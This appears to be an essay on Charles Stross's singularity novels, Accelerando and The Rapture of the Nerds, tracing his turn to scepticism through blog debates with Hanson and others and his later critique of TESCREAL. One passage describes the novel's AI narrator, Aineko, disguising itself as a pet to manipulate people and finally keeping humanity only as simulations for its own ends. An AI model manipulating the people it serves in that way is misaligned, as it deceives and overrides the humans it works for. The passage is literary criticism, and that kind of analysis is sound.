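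The Stone City complained that Stross had accidentally described a nirvana, in which posthumans give up competing for resources, and then changed his mind around the seventh story. He may well have, given how he wrote the book, but the later version follows better from the earlier chapters than the nirvana does. Minds descended from companies that won by outpacing their rivals would be unlikely to stop competing, and by the eighth story even Economics 2.0 is becoming obsolete in an arms race.

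### Taking the planets apart

In the first story, Manfred tells his investor over drinks that anything that isn't thinking isn't working, so people should dismantle the Moon and Mars and build matrioshka brains. Call to Reason's *A Book* reproduces this enthusiastic speech. Seventy years later, Manfred is campaigning to get people out of the way of the results.

Machines break up Mercury first, then Venus, Mars and the Moon. Jupiter takes longer because lifting its mass out of its own gravity takes so much energy. Stross says this would take centuries even with the Sun's entire output, and he is right, since the real figure is about two hundred years. Earth survives for a while, but the half-built shells block so much sunlight that its plants begin to starve. Sensible people try to leave before the superhuman minds, which they call the Vile Offspring, recycle the planet to fill a gap. Stross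 never shows what these minds are thinking. He compares a human trying to understand them to a tapeworm trying to follow its host's conversation.

Although the minds in *Accelerando* can transform a solar system, they mostly stay in their own because of delay and bandwidth. To a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, the little over eight minutes that light takes to get from the Sun to the Earth would feel like nearly sixteen years. An exchange of messages with Amber's brown dwarf would take six years, which the mind would experience as six million. The shells also do so much computing that a link to the outside can carry only a small fraction of it, so a mind that left would have to leave most of itself behind. If it ever returned, the economy would have changed beyond recognition. This is Stross's answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows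 no sign of other civilisations. In the novel, those civilisations have turned into matrioshka brains and don't want to travel.

The LessWrong poster did not believe it. Most minds might prefer to stay, the poster argued, but one that sent out self-copying probes would eventually consume everything within reach, and some people would surely rather own an empty system than live in the slums of a crowded one. Another commenter added that even minds with very short horizons could trade claims on distant resources through a chain of contracts, each valued by the next. These objections are sound. Stross has explained why a typical mind would stay at home, but the sky would be quiet only if every mind did. He also breaks his own rule, since "Survivor" mentions intelligences the size of galaxies. This matters to the plot because humans survive around dim stars only as long as nobody stronger wants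 the material.

### Who is left at the end

In 2011 Fourmilab summarised *Accelerando* as the story of the human species' "transcendence". The more guarded LessWrong post addresses people who expect AI to arrive gradually, with power spread among many parties and some version of the normal economy carrying on, and offers the book as a picture of where that might lead. The poster thought the story too optimistic and doubted that recognisable humans would survive as well as they do in it. A related post, *Nice-ish Smooth Takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, guesses that even a gentle take-off would end with most biological humans dying, or dying out, ten to eighty years later.

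Stross objected in the comments that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than that. He said the poster had missed that the narrator is Aineko, which begins as Manfred's robot cat and grows into a superintelligence. Aineko looks like a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate. He added that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and that the survivors in the last chapter are simulations Aineko runs for its own purposes. In a blunter Hacker News comment in May 2026, he said nobody should call the book techno-optimistic or pro-AI, because by the end "our entire species is extinct", surviving only in the memory of something arguably not alive.

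Parts of this are plainly in the novel. Earth is gone by the last story, and when most people with bodies still lived there, the cities on Saturn held only a few million. Stross has the timing slightly wrong, since there are still at least six billion humans in the eighth story's bulletin, but few of them can have escaped. The bulletins also make more sense if the narrator is superhuman. The narrator addresses the reader as "human" in the second story and "little tapeworm" in the eighth, and describes the settlement of the brown dwarf as an infestation.

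The claim that the final survivors are all simulations is harder to find in the book. The bulletin in "Survivor" presents them as human beings whose grandparents would mostly recognise them, and who live rich lives and benefit somewhat from not being too intelligent. A reader who already knows about the people dumped on Saturn can suspect that the survivors are copies too, and an untrustworthy narrator would hardly admit it. But in the same story Aineko promises to leave the family alone for ever if Manfred accepts an offer. It would be strange to bargain like this with characters in one's own simulation, unless the bargain is part of the experiment. Stross's explanation is possible, but a careful reader could finish the book without thinking of it.

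Stross's explanation of the book has also grown darker. In 2012 he described it as non-cynical. In his crib sheet of May 2013 he wrote that it only looks like techno-optimism, that "horrible things are happening" in the background, and that the cat is a puppet worked by an abusive monster. In that account, the Vile Offspring wipe out most of humanity and bring people back in mutilated form. By 2026 he was describing the whole species as extinct. Some readers have come to a darker view on their own. One wrote in eamag's thread that the futurism had excited him when he was young, and that he realised the book was a tragedy only when he reread it fifteen or twenty years later.

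## The Rapture of the Nerds and Stross's turn to scepticism

Stross started *The Rapture of the Nerds* while he was still writing *Accelerando*. He had a thousand words about a man who wakes up in a bathtub after a wild posthuman party, and did not know how to continue. He emailed them to Cory Doctorow, a novelist and co-editor of the blog Boing Boing whom he had not yet met. Doctorow wrote a bit more and sent the story back. Stross told Newcomb's readers in 2012 that the resulting novella, "Jury Service", read as if they had written it on a dare. According to Lebkowsky's interview, SciFi.com published it in 2002, and by November 2003 the two were working on a sequel, "Appeals Court", due in the magazine *Argosy* the following year. Later the publisher Tom Doherty heard about the stories and asked his editors to buy the book, so Stross and Doctorow wrote a new second half for the novel, which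 came out in 2012.

The novel is hard to use as evidence of what either man believed, because they took turns adding between 300 and 2,500 words, and each edited every addition the other made before continuing. Stross said that reading the result felt oddly as if somebody else had written it.

The story takes place near the end of the twenty-first century. About a billion people still live on Earth, most of them happily. The rest have moved into a cloud of tiny machines so thick that it hides the Sun. This is another matrioshka brain like the one in *Accelerando*, where the loss of sunlight starves the Earth's plants, but here the uploaded minds mostly leave the planet alone. When their attention wanders, they send it spam containing designs for technologies that could ruin an industry or a religion. Somebody always falls for what the summary quoted by Newcomb calls "get-evolved-quick schemes",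 so people chosen at random have to do Tech Jury Service and decide which inventions to release. Huw, a Welshman who dislikes technology and most people, tries to do his duty despite an itchy "technovirus" and some awful moments on bathroom floors.

Much of the comedy comes from giving godlike minds petty habits. Moravec promised uploaded people speed, safety and freedom to travel. The uploads in *The Rapture of the Nerds* have all of these, but they still send junk mail. When Huw reaches the cloud, he gets a remote control with a slider that adjusts his emotions and intellect. Religious characters dose him with "transcendotropics", which give him a vision of the absolute. Even the threat to the Earth sounds like office work. R. U. Sirius, who had enjoyed the parody in *Singularity Sky*, described the threat as posthumans deciding to throw the remaining humans into the trash icon.

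### An argument with *Accelerando*

Stross told Newcomb's readers that he saw *The Rapture of the Nerds* as "to some extent an argument with" *Accelerando*, which he called "a non-cynical look at a singularity". He said a few days later that he had been testing to destruction some ideas he had treated "rather less critically" in the earlier novel. Anyone who read the two in the order he wrote them, *Accelerando* from 1998 to 2004 and *The Rapture of the Nerds* from 2003 to 2011, would see how his attitude had changed.

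"Jury Service", the novella that became the first half of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, was published in 2002, two years before the last *Accelerando* story. It therefore belongs to the same period as the book it is supposedly criticising. Stross also admitted that the novella had not started as a critique of anyone. Sirius had expected something more savage, and Stross replied, in Newcomb's interview, that it is difficult to attack today's dreamers in a story where their dreams have already come true. By the time he and Doctorow were thinking about criticism, they had to work with what they had already written. If the novel records a change of mind, it is more likely to appear in the second half.

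Newcomb asked both writers which ideas had made them rethink their assumptions. Stross could not name a moment when he changed his mind, and said his beliefs did not "turn on a dime". Over years he had come to an "uneasy realization" that belief in the singularity, for all its hard-headed rationalism, was "*structurally* isomorphic with millenarian christianity", minus the cult of Jesus. Millenarian Christians expect a sudden end to the present world, after which the saved live for ever. Stross then looked for a historical connection between the two beliefs and believed he had found one, which the characters discuss late in the novel.

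Doctorow had also come to see a religious side to his enthusiasm for transcendence through technology, but he described that enthusiasm as "ongoing". He said that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its most ardent promoters. He wanted to be funny about something he took seriously, and he thought the book showed "measured ambivalence" and no contempt. Stross partly agreed. He told Newcomb's readers that he would find it kind of cool if everyone uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow. "I'm a skeptic, not a hater," he wrote, though he would not call himself an optimist either.

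### "Three arguments against the singularity"

Stross had set out his doubts in more detail in a June 2011 post on *Charlie's Diary*, which he wrote because readers of *Accelerando* kept emailing him, assuming he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". CodeProject reproduces the post as *Three arguments against the singularity*. He summed up his real opinion as "Santa Claus doesn't exist". He conceded that he could not prove that a hard take-off would never happen or that uploading would never work, but offered guesses about how likely they were.

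Stross's first argument is that people are unlikely to build AI of human ability, which Vinge's route to superintelligence requires. Human intelligence, he argued, grew out of human bodies and lasted because it helped primates survive and breed. Most of what it does for a primate is useless to a machine or its owner. People want computers that understand speech and take hints, but not a self-driving car that argues about the destination or a robot housekeeper that spends its day watching sport on television. Engineers would therefore leave out laziness, moods and, above all, motives of the machine's own.

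There were moral obstacles too. If consciousness gives human life its value, switching off a conscious program might be murder, and breeding thousands of near-conscious programs to keep the best might be genocide. Societies might restrict such research as they restrict destructive research on human embryos.

Stross had in mind a design that would avoid these problems. He took it from the novelist Karl Schroeder and used it in his own novel *Rule 34*. Some people with brain damage project their sense of self onto an outside object. An AI built on the same principle would locate its self in the person it served and experience that person's needs as its own. Stross thought it would be no more likely to start improving itself for its own purposes than your right hand would be.

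In the post, Stross had recommended the economist Robin Hanson's own doubts about self-improving AI. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, where he called the post "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He said most thoughtful believers in the singularity would agree that programmers will try to make AI helpful and leave out human failings, but that this does not settle when such AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will be confined to one place, or how fast the economy will grow as a result.

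Hanson is right, and his objection goes further than he took it. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines, whether or not it wants to design them. An obedient AI will do just as well if its owner tells it to design a better AI, and owners have every reason to give that order. Stross had already shown this in *Accelerando*, where the companies begin as obedient software and still end up displacing humanity.

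Other replies attacked the premise that nobody would want an AI with its own aims. A commenter called Simon wrote that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build one tomorrow and damn the consequences. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a response that proposed putting people back into the picture of the singularity. This is a real gap in Stross's case, because a person whose intelligence has been amplified by machines already has motives. Vinge had preferred amplification as a route to the singularity, and Stross had taken it seriously in 2003.

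Stross made his best point in the comments, where he agreed with a reader who suspected that a mind could hardly increase its own intelligence quickly without breaking itself. He added that the human brain may be so highly optimised for running "a shaved plains ape" that nobody can easily modify it. A new AI might also have to spend months learning about the world like a baby, "trying to eat its left foot". A commenter in a LessWrong thread from the same summer, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, similarly argued that people's failure so far to build an AI as clever as themselves suggests that minds at our level are poor at the job, so a machine at our level might not improve itself quickly either. These are reasons to expect a take-off to be slow, but they do not rule it out.

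The second argument concerns uploading, which Stross considered possible in principle. He predicted "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading became common. He explained in the comments that a believer would face two possibilities. If people have immortal souls, an upload is either a soulless imitation, which makes uploading a form of killing, or a soul cut off from God. If the upload really is the person, there was never a soul, and the believer's dead relatives are gone. He expected either possibility to cause a worse fight than the one over abortion.

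Several readers thought Stross underestimated how well religions adapt. One pointed out that abortion is widespread and has not ended religion. Another, who believed in the soul, wrote that Christians had long discussed intelligent beings without souls, such as dwarfs, and could put uploads in the same category. In any case, a war over uploading would be a reason to expect uploading to arrive late and violently, and Stross himself forecast that it might arrive.

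Stross had a better objection to uploading as a way of life. He quoted Moravec, who in 1993 had compared a human mind in cyberspace to a person in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Native programs would handle data directly, while the human would need a simulated body and world, which take computing power to run. Uploads would have a strong economic incentive to remove them. But Stross suspected that people could not do without them, because evolution had shaped us for bodies and for the company of other living things, and he expected the body to be the hardest part of uploading. Hanson accepted that unmodified uploads would eventually lose out, but he wanted to know whether they would arrive before powerful AI and how long slightly modified ones would dominate in the meantime.

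That question matters because uploads would get around the first argument. One commenter noted that an uploaded person would already have human motives and might run much faster than real time. Stross answered that the hardware would not allow it, since chip makers were about to run out of room to shrink their circuits. He had made the same prediction about Moore's Law in 2003.

The last of the three topics is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we probably are too. Stross could not disprove this, and he saw why it appealed as an afterlife without a god. But he doubted that anyone able to run such a simulation would bother with ancestors as primitive as us, and he noted that people inside one could not test the idea.

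Hanson replied that what matters is the number of descendants multiplied by the small fraction who are interested in running simulations. Suppose there are eventually 10²⁰ descendants, and one in a million runs a single simulation of a thousand people. There would then be 10¹⁷ simulated people, about a million times the roughly 10¹¹ who have ever lived on Earth. Stross's objection therefore works only if almost no descendants are interested, and in *Accelerando* he had imagined superhuman minds recreating the dead for reasons nobody could work out. But his practical conclusion still holds. None of the three ideas tells anyone much about how to live, and he thought it unwise to plan on their coming true in his lifetime.

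A reader of Overcoming Bias quoted a comment in which Stross was milder still: "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." He was tired of a "cheerleader squad" that demanded to know exactly when they could upload and leave their bodies behind. Hanson had guessed that Stross wrote the post out of revulsion at such fans. That revulsion probably explains the tone, and it suggests that by 2011 Stross had distanced himself more from people who believed in the singularity than from the idea itself.

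His forecast was firmer than his arguments. He predicted that there would be no hard take-off, no slow one, "or any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst", and that machines would instead grow more attentive to our needs, with the intelligence of a "serving hand". Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* quoted the passage in June 2011. By late 2026 AI models did serve their owners, as Stross expected, but their work included writing code and helping the companies that built them with research on the next models, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that excluded even a slow take-off. His caution about uploading has held up much better, since nobody has uploaded a human being. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's whole brain, but a wiring diagram is still a long way from a running mind, and the fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons while a human's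 has some 86 billion.

### The singularity as religion

Less than a month after the three arguments, Stross published a post on what he had found while looking for the Christian roots of the singularity. Boing Boing (2011) summarised it on 2 July. Nikolai Fyodorov, an unorthodox Russian Orthodox thinker of the nineteenth century, believed that evolution was leading humanity towards perfection and that death was the clearest sign of how imperfect it still was. He thought a war on death would unite everyone against one enemy. Victory would mean making the living immortal and resurrecting the dead. The Earth would then be overcrowded, so people would have to settle the oceans and space. Fyodorov's followers became known as cosmists.

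The resemblance to the Extropians' programme is striking. Stross asked whether transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, was a secular theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity", and whether the answer should affect how people judge it. The New Atlantis quoted the question and found the likeness interesting, but was more cautious about claiming influence.

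That caution is justified, because two groups who dislike death and believe in progress could easily arrive at immortality, resurrection and space travel without reading each other. The ideas the American transhumanists discussed also have well-documented local origins. Vinge built on Good and on the growth of computing power, Moravec on robotics, and Bradbury on Dyson's physics, and none of them needed Fyodorov. Stross himself weakened the case for descent when he told Newcomb's readers that these apocalyptic ideas were circulating among Jewish sects before Christianity and were probably older still. A resemblance is weaker evidence of who got an idea from whom when the idea is old and widespread.

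Proving that the idea of the singularity descends from religion would not settle whether a singularity will happen. The LessWrong thread on Stross's post also discussed a paper by Bringsjord that called belief in the singularity fideistic, or based on faith. One commenter replied that people who think the singularity improbable should give arguments against it, and the same applies to Stross. The parallel with the Rapture may explain why some people find the singularity attractive and expect it within their own lifetimes. It is a good reason to check their reasoning carefully, but it cannot show that machines will not become cleverer than people.

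Stross nevertheless relied on the comparison more over time. He adopted the term TESCREAL from Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live far in the future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that this bundle of ideologies was helping to drive the race to build AI smarter than humans, and traced the bundle to the eugenics movement. Stross preferred the religious explanation. In his interview with AFP, which Black Belt News Network carried, he said that TESCREAL is what happens when bright, technologically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". He called Christianity a template for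 faiths that combine ideas borrowed from everywhere.

### An apology for science fiction

In November 2023 Stross gave a talk in Stuttgart entitled "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title refers to a joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. Werdmuller (2023), in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, quotes Stross's "heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchy. Stross said that rich men had read cyberpunk novels when they were young and mistaken a dystopia for a road map. Willison (2023) quotes him as saying that science fiction writers are "not futurists" but "entertainers".

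The talk came shortly after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Stross thought the "whole panicky agenda" there came from stories by people like him. *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), a blog post with long extracts, quotes him calling this "bullshit". He accused the very rich of manipulating investors with half-remembered fiction, and of spending medical resources on their own immortality when the world needed a better COVID vaccine. In 2011 he had said he could not rule out the singularity, but now he was treating concern about powerful AI as a by-product of popular entertainment. This overlooks that Good was a mathematician, not a novelist, and that Vinge had made his case in a paper as well as in fiction.

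He repeated the argument in a 2023 article for Scientific American, which urged technology billionaires to stop building the futures they had read about as boys. His examples included Elon Musk's plans for Mars, Jeff Bezos's plans for orbital habitats, and the ten billion dollars that Mark Zuckerberg spent on a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. He traced the genre's politics to Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing Stories* in 1926 and mixed faith in technology with capitalism and frontier colonialism, and to the editor John W. Campbell, whom he called a racist and a red-baiter. He argued that later writers recycled what they had read, like a language model trained on the output of earlier models. He described TESCREAL as "essentially a theological program" that enriches its high priests, and wrote that science fiction had passed cosmism on to it.

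The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that it is hard to find a Torment Nexus on this list, since novelists usually present space settlements and longer lives as good things. Smith also noticed that Stross was making two nearly opposite complaints, that billionaires misread warnings as instructions and that they understand Gernsback and Campbell correctly and absorb their politics. He also doubted the second complaint, because readers can choose among writers of every political persuasion, and a billionaire who learns from science fiction that billionaires are admirable probably wanted to hear that.

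Zuckerberg is the strongest example of misreading, since *Snow Crash* is set in a country that has fallen apart. Stross's idea has caught on, and Boucher and McAvan (2026) describe misreading as the generally agreed explanation of how technology billionaires use science fiction. The explanation fits *Accelerando* less well. *There and Back Again*, a scholarly article, names that novel and one of Doctorow's as books that make radical futures seem normal and so encourage belief in the singularity and uploading. If Stross meant *Accelerando* as a horror story, as he now maintains, then readers who came away believing in the singularity had misread it. But in 2012 he said that he had written about those ideas uncynically and "rather less critically" than he would later. In that case, those readers understood him fairly well, and he had more to apologise for.
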